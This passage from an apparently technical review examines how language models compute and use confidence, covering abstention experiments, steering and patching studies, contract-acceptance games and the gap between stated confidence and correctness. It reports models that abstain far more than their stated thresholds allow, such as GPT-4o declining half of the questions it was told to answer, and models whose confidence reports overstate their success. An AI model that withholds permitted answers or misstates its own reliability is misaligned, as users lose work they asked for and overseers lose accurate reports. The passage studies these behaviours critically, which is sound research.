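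Matsnev had agents give two scores. Before acting, the agent rated how incomplete the request was on a scale that defined 0, 0.5 and 1. After choosing an action, it rated its confidence that the action would make progress. Matsnev tested this on five models, removing important details from the tasks half of the time. In simulated household tasks, the average F1 score for asking for clarification at the right times was 73% higher than with a single confidence score. The two-score prompt also told the agent to ask for clarification whenever the first rating reached 0.5, which may account for some of the gain.

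Action confidence was inaccurate even when it had its own score. GPT-5.1's confidence was higher than its success rate on every benchmark, by an average of 0.24 to 0.66 depending on the benchmark and the prompt. Part of that gap may exist because the agent rated whether its latest action would make progress, while the success rate measured whether it completed the whole task.

For the slot machine, the questions could be worded as follows.

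| Quantity | Question for the model | What to compare the answer with |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental confidence | "What share of spins does this machine win in the long run? Give your best estimate and a range that has a 95% chance of containing the true share." | The true win rate, and the range from the Beta distribution |
| Prediction of the next outcome | "What is the probability that the next spin wins?" | The result of the next spin |
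| Decisional confidence | "You chose STOP. What is the probability that this machine wins less than half of its spins, so that stopping was the better choice?" | Whether the true win rate is below 0.5 |

The simplest check on a 95% range is its coverage, or how often it contains the true value, which should be about 95% of the time. A model could achieve perfect coverage by always answering "0 to 1", so *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) also measures how wide the ranges are compared with the estimates. The Winkler score, which *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) uses, combines the two. For a 95% range from *l* to *u*, it is

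(*u* − *l*) + 40 × (the distance by which the range misses the true value),

and lower is better. Suppose that the true win rate is 0.35 and the model has seen 2 wins in 10. The range from the Beta distribution, 0.06 to 0.52, contains the true rate and scores 0.46. A range of 0.20 to 0.30 looks more precise, but it misses by 0.05 and scores 2.10.

The model's range should also fit the evidence it has seen, so the table includes the Beta distribution. After 10 spins the range should be wide, and after 100 it should be about 35% as wide if the observed win rate is similar. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) compared the updates of seven models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, with ideal ones. Larger models generally used accumulating evidence better, but their updates only occasionally matched the ideal ones. Newer models may do better, especially if they can run calculations.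 *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) concludes that current models with suitable tools could already handle complex updates of this kind in scientific work.

Testing decisional confidence requires a Brier score or a calibration check, in which choices made with 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time. AUROC can be added to measure whether right choices tend to get higher confidence scores than wrong ones. Dubedy's machines wouldn't work well for these tests, because STOP always has the higher expected profit on the Biased Low machine and the two choices have equal expected profit on the Fair one. An experimenter could instead draw a new win rate between 0 and 1 at random for each session. The Beta distribution would then give exactly the right beliefs about the win rate for any history, and STOP and PLAY would each sometimes be a mistake.

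If the model answers all three questions in one reply, it may repeat the same number. Asking each question in a separate copy of the conversation, after the model has chosen, would be safer because no question could then affect the choice or the answers to the others.

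## Does a model's confidence guide its choices, and when is it computed?

A model answering a question chooses an answer and then chooses whether to commit to it or instead decline to reply, check its work or pass the question to someone else. Decisional confidence is confidence in an answer the model has already picked, so it can't explain why the model picked that answer, but it could affect whether the model commits to it. A quiz separates these choices better than a slot machine does, because in a quiz a model can favour an answer and still decline to give it.

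### Answering with and without a way out

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 hard factual questions, each with four options, to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. For a question about who received an engineering award in 2010, the wrong options included Linus Pauling and "Golden Gate".

In Phase 1, the models had to choose one of the four options. The researchers took the probability that a model gave to its chosen option as its log-probability confidence. These probabilities are often too extreme, so the researchers first divided the logits *z* by a constant *τ*:

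*C*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*τ*) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ/*τ*).

A *τ* above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme without changing their order. The researchers used a separate set of questions to find the *τ* that best matched confidence to accuracy, which was 4.1 for GPT-4o. They also measured verbal confidence by showing each model its answer in a new prompt and asking how likely the answer was to be right, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

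Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything.

The models gave their Phase 1 answers when they had no way to abstain, so confidence from that phase can't simply be another expression of the decision to abstain. The researchers used it to predict that decision:

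Pr(abstain) = σ(*β*₀ + *β*₁*C* + *β*₂*D*).

Here *C* is the Phase 1 confidence, *D* is how often GPT-4o answered that question correctly over 20 runs with the options shuffled, and σ again squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model is equally likely to answer or abstain when the sum in brackets is zero, which happens at a confidence of

*C** = −(*β*₀ + *β*₂*D*)/*β*₁.

For GPT-4o, this implicit threshold was about 77%, but that figure is doubtful. The published coefficients for a version of the equation with confidence alone (*β*₀ = 2.746 and *β*₁ = −4.871) give a threshold of 56%, and adding difficulty, a weak predictor, shouldn't change it that much.

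The relationship between confidence and abstention is much clearer than the exact threshold. A rise of 0.1 in GPT-4o's confidence lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. Confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty, topic and wording, or how readily a Wikipedia search turned up relevant text. The fit was still modest (a pseudo-R² of 0.106, where 1 is perfect), so much of GPT-4o's abstaining remains unexplained. Verbal confidence improved the predictions for all four models, although it was a poorer guide to whether the answer was right.

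A confounder could still produce these results. For example, an obscure name in a question might lower the model's confidence and separately trigger a habit of declining questions about obscure people. Controlling for topic and difficulty makes this less likely but can't rule it out, so the researchers used activation steering.

### Did steering change the confidence or the decision?

Phase 3 used Gemma, whose activations are accessible. For each question with the abstain option, the researchers calculated a margin,

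*m* = max(*C*₁, …, *C*₄) − *C*(abstain),

which is the model's confidence in its best answer minus its confidence in abstaining. From questions that Gemma had answered correctly, they took 25 with large margins and 25 with small ones. Their steering vector was the difference between the two groups' average activations at the last token of the prompt. They added or subtracted it while Gemma worked through 500 new questions.

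Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The added vectors were small, at most 6% of the usual size of the activations, and the effect grew steadily with their size. Kumaran and colleagues did not test random vectors of the same size, but those would be unlikely to move abstention so smoothly in both directions, so the confidence vector clearly affects whether Gemma abstains.

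It is less clear that the vector represents confidence. Gemma's average confidence in the answer was higher on the large-margin questions than on the small-margin ones (0.64 against 0.29), but its probability of abstaining was also lower (0.12 against 0.27). Answering and abstaining were almost tied on the small-margin questions, so the vector points from questions on which Gemma nearly abstained to questions on which it clearly favored answering. Adding the vector should reduce abstention whether it represents an assessment of the answer or only an inclination to answer. Esakkiraja and colleagues' vector, built from runs with and without a tool call, is similarly ambiguous.

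The researchers used mediation analysis to find out how the steering worked. They divided its effect between two routes:

- Confidence redistribution: the change in confidence in the best answer, minus the change in confidence in abstaining.
- Policy change: how much more or less often the model abstains at a given level of confidence in its best answer.

Redistribution accounted for 67.1% of the effect and policy change for 26.2%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that steering reduces abstention mainly by changing confidence.

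That conclusion has a serious problem, because a large share for the redistribution route was likely whatever the vector represented. The redistribution measure is the change in *m*. Gemma always gave the option with the highest probability, so it abstained exactly when *C*(abstain) was greater than its confidence in every answer, which makes *m* negative. Any intervention that turns an abstention into an answer therefore has to change *m*, even one that only suppresses the digit for abstaining. The share probably isn't 100% because the measure records how far *m* moved from its starting point on each question, rather than where it ended up.

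The accompanying rise in confidence is also partly arithmetic, since the probabilities of the four answers and of abstaining have to add up to 1. Before steering, Gemma's best answer had an average probability of 0.37 and abstaining had 0.25. If steering only cut the probability of abstaining to 0.10, the best answer would rise to 0.37 × 0.90/0.75, or about 0.44, even though it would be no more likely relative to the other three answers than before.

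The study's controls address other objections. It used only correctly answered questions, so the vector can't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. It also balanced the groups across options 1 to 4, so the vector doesn't favour any one of those digits. The researchers compared each question with its own unsteered result and repeated the mediation analysis with difficulty included. The redistribution share was then 71.0%, or 70.5% with a difficulty score based on Gemma's own answers. Question difficulty therefore doesn't explain the result, but none of these checks separates confidence in an answer from reluctance to abstain.

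Kumaran and colleagues defend building the vector from Phase 2 by arguing that a steering vector should come from the context in which it will be used. That probably makes the steering more effective, but it also means the vector partly encodes the decision to answer or abstain. A cleaner test would build the vector from Phase 1, where the model could not abstain, and add it in Phase 2. It would also check whether the probabilities of the four answers, rescaled to add up to 1, became more concentrated on one of them.

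Such a vector looks feasible. In Phase 1, a probe at the last token before the answer explained 58% of the variation in Gemma's log-probability confidence and 39% of the variation in its verbal confidence. Activations at the same point also helped predict which questions Gemma would later decline, beyond what either kind of confidence could. The nature of this extra information is unknown. It could be a judgement that none of the options looks right, because the Phase 2 prompt suggested that some questions had no correct option. Such a judgement would be about the question at least as much as about the model.

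Steering also did little to improve Gemma's choice of which questions to answer. Between the strongest push towards high confidence and the strongest push towards low confidence, the share of questions it answered fell from 93% to 33.5%, but its accuracy on them rose only from 53.7% to 59.2%. This small gain doesn't settle what the vector represents, because Gemma's log-probability confidence was a weak guide to correctness (AUROC 0.63). Accuracy might have risen little even if Gemma had kept only the answers it was most confident in.

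### Telling a model how confident it has to be

In Phase 4, the researchers instructed the model to rate its confidence privately, answer if the rating was above a threshold stated in the prompt, and otherwise choose the fifth option, which now meant asking for help. They varied the threshold from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten.

The models abstained more often at higher thresholds, and this effect is causal because the experimenters set the thresholds. At any given threshold, the models were also more likely to answer questions on which they had been confident in Phase 1. For GPT-4o, adding that confidence as a predictor alongside the threshold raised the pseudo-R² from 0.105 to 0.241.

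The models didn't follow the threshold literally. A model that did, if it were 80% confident, would answer when the threshold was below 80% and abstain when it was higher. The last column of the table gives the threshold at which each model was equally likely to answer or abstain.

| | Abstained in Phase 2 | Implicit threshold in Phase 2 | Switching point at 80% confidence in Phase 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
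| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 77% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 38% | 54% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 68% | 67% |

GPT-4o was the most cautious. With 80% confidence and an instruction to abstain only below 46%, it still abstained half the time.

Gemma hardly responded to the original instruction, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made it abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. Gemma can evidently adjust how often it abstains when instructed to, but results from a prompt chosen this way don't show how reliably it would do so with ordinary wording.

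The analysis of Phase 4 also strengthens the objection to Phase 3. When Kumaran and colleagues measured GPT-4o's confidence in its best answer during Phase 4, higher confidence went with less abstention (a correlation of −0.91), and the threshold seemed to have little influence of its own. They conclude that confidence measured at this stage already incorporates the decision to abstain, so they prefer the Phase 1 measure. That reasoning is persuasive, but it also applies to Phase 3, where the vector and both mediators come from probabilities measured while the model could abstain.

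The study therefore provides good evidence that confidence measured beforehand predicts whether a model will commit, and that models can adjust how much confidence they require. The evidence that confidence causes the commitment is weaker, because the intervention may have affected the decision directly.

### Computed on request or stored in advance?

If a model works out its stated confidence score only when asked, the score can't reflect anything that guided an earlier choice. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) compares two accounts of when this happens. In the just-in-time account, the model does nothing specific to confidence until the request, then looks back at the question and answer to assess them. In the cached account, the model assesses the answer automatically, stores the result in its activations and retrieves it when asked.

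Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions. The prompt contained a question, Gemma's earlier answer, a newline, instructions for rating confidence, and "Confidence:", in that order. At the newline after the answer, Gemma hadn't yet processed the request for a rating, so any confidence present there can't be a response to that request.

In the first experiment, which used steering, the researchers averaged Gemma's activations over 25 answers it had rated "Almost certain" and over 25 it had rated "No chance", then took the difference. Adding this vector at the newline raised the later rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating. The same procedure had no effect at the next token. This counts against the view that nothing before the request influences the score. Steering also worked at the final colon, but in later layers, as expected if the information moved from the newline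 to the colon.

Steering shows that a position can influence the rating, but the added vector might have an effect that the position's normal activations don't. The researchers used patching to test the normal activations. They replaced the words of the answer with meaningless averages, which drove Gemma's ratings down to the lowest category. Then they restored the original activations at the newline alone, in one layer. This recovered about 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring those at the next token recovered none, so the newline's normal activations must carry some of the information behind the rating.

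To test whether Gemma uses those activations or they are only a spare copy, the researchers left the answer intact and replaced the activations at the newline with an average over high- and low-confidence answers, a procedure called noising. Noising disrupted some of the ratings, but the same replacement at the next token did not. So Gemma normally makes some use of the information at the newline.

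The newline activations carry some information about confidence as well as the answer's content, so they don't just store the answer for Gemma to assess later. The researchers showed this by taking the newline activations from one question and putting them into another. When the donor answer had a low rating and the recipient a high one, the recipient's rating fell, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between answers with similar ratings had much less effect, although they also brought in activations from an unrelated answer.

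Finally, the researchers blocked attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. Using a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, they stopped the model from drawing directly on the question and answer at the final colon. This changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. Blocking the newline instead changed about 21%. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that the model assesses the answer from scratch at the final colon.

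Some of the computation may still happen after the model is asked for its confidence. In the longer prompt, more than a hundred tokens of instructions separated the newline from the final colon, and blocking the colon's access to the newline had no effect. Information probably reached the colon through those instructions, and the model could also have assessed the answer while processing them. When the researchers blocked every later token's access to the answer, 70% of the ratings changed. When they restored access for the newline alone, 40% changed. The newline therefore passes on a substantial part of the information, but other tokens matter too. Kumaran and colleagues describe caching as the dominant route, not the only one.

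The main results held for mathematics problems, a broad multiple-choice test and the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. They held only partly for the reasoning model Magistral Small, where patching and swapping at the newline worked but noising had no effect, apparently because the information was also available in the reasoning before the answer.

The word "automatically" may be too strong. In these experiments, Gemma was reading an answer, and the prompt opened with a statement that it would see an answer it had given before. That sentence doesn't mention a rating, but it could lead the model to evaluate what follows. Varying it would show how much the stored assessment depends on it.

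Even with that reservation, the model doesn't seem to invent the score when it reports it. If GPT-4.1 works in the same way, its "confidence 65" may draw on an assessment it made immediately after writing STOP, too late to influence that choice but before it wrote the score. However, Dubedy's prompt asked for the score in advance, so GPT-4.1 could also have begun assessing its options earlier.

### First-order and second-order confidence

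Neuroscientists disagree about where confidence comes from. On a first-order account, confidence is read from the same signal that produced the decision, so a strong preference for an answer is the same thing as high confidence in it. On a second-order account, confidence comes from a further evaluation of the decision, which uses partly different information. This lets a second-order system choose an answer and then recognise that it is probably wrong, which a purely first-order system can't do because the same evidence determines both its answer and its confidence.

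On the first-order account, a language model's verbal confidence should follow the probabilities of its answer's tokens. Kumaran and colleagues summarised those probabilities in six ways, including their average and their minimum. Together the six summaries explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, and activations at the newline explained a further 38%. Steering, patching and noising at the last token before the answer, where the model generates the answer's first token, had no noticeable effect on the ratings.

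These results favour a second-order account, but they don't show that the model evaluates the answer well. The extra 38% could include features unrelated to whether the answer is right, such as how familiar a name looks, that influence both the activations and the rating.

Steering before the answer had a large effect in the abstention study, while the study of verbal ratings found no effect at that position. The tasks explain at least part of the difference. The abstention study used multiple-choice questions, so the model had already seen every option and could compare them. In the ratings study, which used open trivia questions, the model had not yet written the answer it would later assess. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a model might use one assessment to decide whether to answer and another to rate its answer afterwards, with some information shared between them.

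A confidence assessment that forms after an answer can still guide what the model does next. Reasoning models often propose an answer partway through their reasoning, then accept it or backtrack and try again. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers added a confidence direction at the last token of the sentence proposing an answer. This affected backtracking more reliably than rewriting the confidence expressed in the reasoning did. So, at least for this choice, the model's internal state can matter more than the confidence or doubt it expresses in words.

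### Accepting contracts

Another way to test whether confidence guides a model's choices is to make it lose money for mistakes. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered Llama, GPT and Claude models a series of nine contracts to write Python functions. Before accepting or declining each contract, the model stated how likely it was to succeed. A correct solution earned $1 and an incorrect one lost $1, so accepting makes money on average only if the chance of success is above one half.

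The researchers chose the tasks so that each had an even chance of being one the model could solve. They ran 512 series and showed each model the results of its earlier contracts as it went along.

All the models overestimated their chances, even after repeated failures. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) also describes models as largely overconfident and poor at adjusting their confidence to past results. But the models' decisions fit their stated estimates. Barkan and colleagues grouped the contracts by how much money the model had at the time, and found the cutoff in estimated chance of success that best separated accepted from declined contracts in each group. For every model, these cutoffs correctly predicted nearly all decisions.

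That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because a model that accepts 95% of its contracts would score 0.95 with a cutoff of zero even if it ignored its estimates. GPT-4.1's acceptance rate hardly changed over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero, which is what accepting everything would earn. Close adherence is more informative for a model such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was accepting only about half of its contracts by the fifth contract.

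The researchers also tested whether the decisions were rational, in the sense of maximising the expected value of some function *u* that increases with wealth. At the cutoff, a model should be indifferent between accepting and declining. If *w* is its current wealth and *p* is the cutoff, then

*p u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*).

Rearranging gives

*u*(*w* + 1) − *u*(*w*) = ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*u*(*w*) − *u*(*w* − 1)).

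With a cutoff of 0.7, for example, gaining the next dollar is worth only 0.43 times as much as keeping the last one, so the model is risk-averse. The reconstructed functions have to increase with wealth, because (1 − *p*)/*p* is positive for any cutoff between 0 and 1 and the researchers set *u*(1) above *u*(0). Barkan and colleagues treat the increase, which they found for every model, as a sign of rationality, but it adds nothing to the evidence from the cutoffs.

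Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimates fell only slightly as it became much more selective. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion, since a small fall can push many estimates below a high cutoff. The failures may instead have made the model more cautious directly, without lowering its stated estimates as much. Estimating a separate cutoff for each number of past failures would help distinguish these explanations.

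The model also wrote its estimate immediately before its decision, in the same reply, and the prompt told it to think about its chances and decline any contract it wasn't confident of completing. The experiment therefore shows that models can act consistently with an estimate they have just written, but not that the same estimate would guide them if nobody asked for it. Kocielnik and colleagues found that, for stated intentions, agreement within a conversation can depend on the report being visible.

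### Decisions without a stated score

The Delegate Game avoids this problem because the model never has to give a score. In *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, a research report on the forum LessWrong, a model could answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate, and the goal was to get as many right answers as possible between them. The model first saw examples of how well the teammate did. The researcher had separately tested the model on every question, and so could check whether it delegated the ones it tended to get wrong.

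Most of the models did so to some extent. The correlation between answering a question in the game and having got it right in the earlier test was at most 0.32, where 1 would mean that the model answered exactly the questions it had got right. Even this may overstate self-knowledge, because a model could delegate long or obscure questions without using any internal sign of confidence. After controlling for some of these surface cues, the report still found a significant relationship on all four sets of questions for five models: Grok-3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek.

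A model can also have useful confidence but use it badly. Grok-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too often, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered too often. In the terms of the abstention study, their thresholds were in the wrong place. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what always answering or always delegating would have achieved, and only on two of the four sets.

A later paper on the same game, *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), compared these decisions with confidence scores that the models gave when asked. It checked both against entropy, a measure of how widely a model had spread its probability over the possible answers in the earlier test. After controls for surface cues, entropy was in most cases more closely related to the decision to answer or delegate than to the stated score. So a model that gives inaccurate confidence scores may still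 have a better signal and be able to act on it.

But knowing whether to answer differs from knowing what the answer will be. In the LessWrong report's Second Chance Game, a model saw a question again without its earlier answer, was told that answer had been wrong, and had to choose a different one. A model that could predict its usual answer would avoid it. After allowing for changes that a neutral prompt also produced, even the best models changed their answers only about a quarter as often as they should have. Some of those changes may have come from choosing more randomly rather than from predicting the old answer. GPT-4.1 showed the strongest evidence of prediction, because it tended to switch to its previous second choice and became less uncertain when it switched.

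## Does stated confidence track being right or being ready to commit?

A high confidence score could mean that an answer is probably right, or only that the model is ready to give it to the user. In June 2026, Kumaran published a test of which interpretation fits better. A model first answered a question. A second prompt contained the question and the model's answer, and the model rated how likely the answer was to be right. A third prompt contained the same question and answer but not the rating, and the model chose whether to give the answer to the user or abstain.

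The rating prompt didn't mention abstaining, so the model couldn't tailor its rating to the upcoming decision. The model also didn't see the rating when deciding, so the rating couldn't have influenced the decision. In Kumaran and colleagues' earlier abstention study, the model chose between four answers and abstaining in one step. Here it had already picked its answer and only had to decide whether to stand by it.

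### The decision-truth gap

Kumaran measured how well each rating predicted two things. For correctness, AUROC is the chance that a right answer has a higher rating than a wrong one. For abstention, it is the chance that an answer the model commits to has a higher rating than one it withholds. The decision-truth gap is the difference:

gap = AUROC(abstention) − AUROC(correctness).

Take four invented answers.

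| Rating | Was the answer right? | What did the model do? |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | Yes | Committed |
| 80 | No | Committed |
| 60 | Yes | Abstained |
| 40 | No | Abstained |

Both committed answers have higher ratings than both withheld ones, so the AUROC for abstention is 1. The right answer has the higher rating in three of the four possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC for correctness is 0.75 and the gap is +0.25.

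Kumaran tested four models that answered without writing out any reasoning: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. They answered trivia questions with four options and harder science and mathematics questions with ten. Each model rated its answers once in words, on the same ten-step scale as in the abstention study, and once as a number from 0 to 100. Kumaran also measured each model's log-probability confidence when it first answered.

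The table gives the average AUROCs and the median gap over the eight combinations of model and question set. The row for numbers leaves out Gemma 4 on the science questions, where the model gave a rating of 100 more than 98% of the time. With that combination included, the median gap for numbers is +0.17.

| | Predicting correctness | Predicting abstention | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating in words | 0.59 | 0.74 | +0.13 |
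| Rating as a number | 0.56 | 0.73 | +0.20 |
| Log-probability confidence | 0.71 | 0.73 | +0.02 |

All three measures predicted abstention about equally well, so the ratings' larger gaps come from predicting correctness less well. This is still a problem for a developer who uses a score to decide which answers to trust. On the trivia questions, GPT-4o's numerical rating had an AUROC of 0.84 for abstention but 0.60 for correctness.

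The abstention prompt repeated the earlier study's false warning that some questions had no correct option. Without the warning, GPT-4o abstained on 35% of the trivia questions instead of 72%, but the median gaps hardly changed (+0.16 for words, +0.20 for numbers and +0.01 for log-probabilities).

The format of a confidence rating can matter as much as which model gives it. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) describes a model that wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain scenarios when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it gave a number.

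Kumaran then tested four reasoning models on four sets of questions: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen 3 235B with its reasoning switched on. Accuracy ranged from 7% to 94%. Ratings in words had a positive gap in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of +0.16. Log-probability confidence was available for seven combinations, and its median gap was close to zero.

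These models had their earlier reasoning in context both when they rated an answer and when they decided whether to commit to it. A phrase such as "I'm not sure about this" in that reasoning could have lowered the rating and made abstaining more likely, so some of the agreement between the ratings and the decisions may come from this shared text.

### A gap without a separate commitment signal

A positive gap can arise even when the rating reflects only the model's estimate of correctness. Suppose a model gives half of its answers a 90% chance of being right and the other half 60%, with perfect calibration, and withholds every answer in the 60% group. The AUROC for abstention is 1 because the rating determines the decision. But some of the 90% answers are wrong and many of the 60% answers are right, so the AUROC for correctness is only 0.70 (counting ties as half), and the gap is +0.30.

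Kumaran recognises this problem and compares two accounts. Let *E* be the model's evidence that its answer is right.

- Noisy estimate: rating = *E* + noise.
- Commit-readiness: rating = *E* + *R*, where *R* is a readiness to commit that has nothing to do with whether the answer is right.

To separate them, Kumaran used log-probability confidence, *L*, as a stand-in for *E* and removed from each rating whatever *L* could predict. This means fitting a straight line,

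rating = *α* + *βL* + *ε*,

and keeping the residual *ε*, the part of the rating that the line misses. If the noisy-estimate account is right, Kumaran argues, *ε* should predict neither correctness nor abstention. If the ratings also contain commit-readiness, it should predict abstention but not correctness.

The results fit the second pattern. For ratings in words, the residual had a median AUROC of 0.64 for abstention and 0.49 for correctness. Kumaran also did the reverse, removing from *L* whatever the rating could predict. What remained of *L* still predicted both abstention (median AUROC 0.63) and correctness (0.69).

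However, the first prediction holds only if the noise enters when the model produces its rating. Noise could also enter earlier, in the estimate behind both the rating and the decision. For example, a familiar name might make a wrong answer seem more likely to be right than it is, which would raise the rating and make the model more willing to commit. The residual would then predict abstention but not correctness, as *R* would, even though the model had only misjudged its chances and had no separate readiness to commit. The residual analysis can't separate these two cases, because an error that affects both the rating and the decision enters the equations in the same way as *R*.

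### Are log-probabilities a good enough stand-in?

Log-probability confidence was the best guide to correctness in these four models, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80. The lowest score, Gemma 3's on trivia, is weak enough that the measure could easily miss much of the model's evidence. Any evidence it missed would stay in the residual and should make the residual predict correctness. The residual mostly didn't predict correctness, which is the best argument for the method.

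The argument is weaker than it looks because the residual's AUROC for correctness is partly an artefact. When a model gives many answers the same rating, their residuals differ only by −*βL*, which ranks those answers in the reverse order of *L*. The extreme case is Gemma 4's numerical ratings on the science questions, almost all of which were 100. There, *L* predicted correctness with an AUROC of about 0.80, and the residual scored 0.215, close to the 0.20 that an exact reversal would give.

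Ratings in words have only ten levels, so a milder version of this could hide a real link between the residual and correctness. In several combinations, the residual's AUROC for correctness was below 0.5. Ties could also produce this reversal, which undermines Kumaran's argument that it rules out the strongest form of the noisy-estimate account. But ties can't explain why the residual predicts abstention, because *L* also predicts abstention, and reversing *L*'s order would lower the residual's AUROC for abstention.

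*L* may miss some relevant evidence for two other reasons. It compares the listed options only with one another, so it can be high when every option looks poor but one looks slightly better than the rest. Kumaran also measured it before the model had given an answer, whereas the rating and abstention prompts both showed the answer. Those two prompts also began with nearly the same sentence, which reminded the model that the answer was its own. These similarities between the prompts may account for some of what ratings and decisions share. Measuring the option probabilities again with the answer shown would help to show how much.

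For reasoning models, *L* is a poor stand-in because they have often put nearly all the probability on one option by the time they answer. Kumaran therefore usually had to cut the reasoning off at 95% of its length and read the probabilities there. Ratings in words predicted correctness better than *L* did in four of the seven combinations.

The log-probabilities therefore show that ratings and later decisions share something that is missing from the initial answer probabilities, but it could be the model's own, possibly mistaken, view of whether it is right.

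### The later decision in Gemma's activations

Kumaran also tested whether Gemma 4's activations at the token immediately after its answer predicted its later decision about abstaining. The earlier work on cached confidence had found information used to produce the rating at the equivalent position in Gemma 3. Gemma 4 hadn't yet seen the abstention prompt at this token, but a probe predicted its decision with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66. The ratings and log-probability confidence combined predicted the decision with an AUROC of about 0.82, so the activations contained information about the decision that these measures didn't capture.

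Kumaran concludes that the decision signal emerges largely after the model commits to an answer, because a probe at the end of the question predicted the decision with an AUROC of only 0.68. But the question ends before the list of options begins, so Gemma may have formed much of the signal while reading the options, before it answered. A probe at the last token before the answer would be a better comparison.

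The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of −0.01 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular). *Not One Belief* (2026) cites a similar result by Miao and Ungar, who found that a probe for accuracy was nearly perpendicular to the direction behind verbal confidence. This evidence is not decisive, because activations have thousands of dimensions, and two unrelated or noisy directions in such a space are nearly always close to perpendicular. The correctness probe was also weak, so its direction is uncertain.

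Gemma 4's behaviour is easier to interpret. On trivia, it abstained on 16.9% of its wrong answers and 14.1% of its right ones. Its decisions to abstain were only weakly related to correctness, so a probe that predicted them well could hardly have predicted correctness too. GPT-4o's decisions were more closely related to correctness on the same questions, as it abstained on 84.6% of its wrong answers and 65.1% of its right ones.

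To test whether the information behind the ratings affects the decision, Kumaran built a steering vector, *v*, from answers with high and low ratings, and another, *l*, from answers with high and low log-probability confidence. Kumaran then removed the overlap with *l* from *v*, as in the test suggested earlier for the "desperate" vector. This left *v*′, the part of *v* specific to the ratings.

Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence along *v*′ made it abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained anyway. The corresponding part of *l* also changed how often it abstained.

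This experiment avoids the main weakness of the earlier steering experiment, whose vector came from prompts in which the model could already abstain. Here the vector came from activations recorded before abstaining was an option. But Kumaran added it at the last token of the abstention prompt, just as the model was about to decide, and compared the results with no steering rather than with random vectors of the same size. Kumaran also used the smallest steering strength that reliably had an effect. The result covers only one model. In Gemma 3, the vectors for ratings and log-probabilities had a cosine similarity of about 0.80, too close for Kumaran to separate them usefully, so the two kinds of confidence may be much less distinct in that model.

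Even if the steering result holds up, it doesn't mean that stating a rating causes the decision. Kumaran thinks that a shared internal state, formed after the answer, influences both, and that the rating expresses only part of that state. On this view, a model's "confidence 65" is a partial report of how ready it is to commit, even though it was asked how likely it was to be right.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated verbal confidence to a small set of model components that respond to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is correct. Changing only the ten most important components made the confidence ratings considerably better calibrated.

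### Raising the cost of a mistake

A penalty for wrong answers should make a model less ready to commit, but it doesn't change the chance that an answer is right. If a rating fell as the penalty rose, that would suggest it was measuring readiness. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* varied the penalty in this way. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost *λ* points and abstaining scored zero, so answering pays only if the chance of being right is at least

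*λ*/(1 + *λ*).

With a penalty of 10 points, that is about 91%.

The models' confidence ratings hardly changed with the penalty, which is consistent with the ratings being estimates of correctness. But the models kept answering almost every question, so ratings that tracked readiness to commit would have hardly changed either. On a very hard set of questions, GPT-5 nano's stated confidence averaged 51% under penalties of 10 or more, yet its decisions matched the best policy for its stated confidence only 19% of the time.

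These results are compatible with Kumaran's, because AUROC measures only whether withheld answers have lower ratings than the others, not whether the model withholds enough answers. When the researchers applied the formula to the models' stated confidence to choose which answers to withhold, GPT-5 nano's average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.69 to almost zero. A rating can therefore be useful to a developer even when the model uses it poorly.

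### Seeing its own answer

Models become more confident in an answer when it appears to be theirs. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked six open models how likely a proposed answer to a question was to be right, placing the answer either in the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message. On average, confidence was higher when the answer was in the model's reply, by 0.16 when the researchers used the probability of the word "true", 0.18 when they asked for a percentage, and 0.27 when they asked for a description such as "somewhat high". For percentages, the difference was 0.015 in Llama 3.1 70B but 0.35 in Qwen3 30B.

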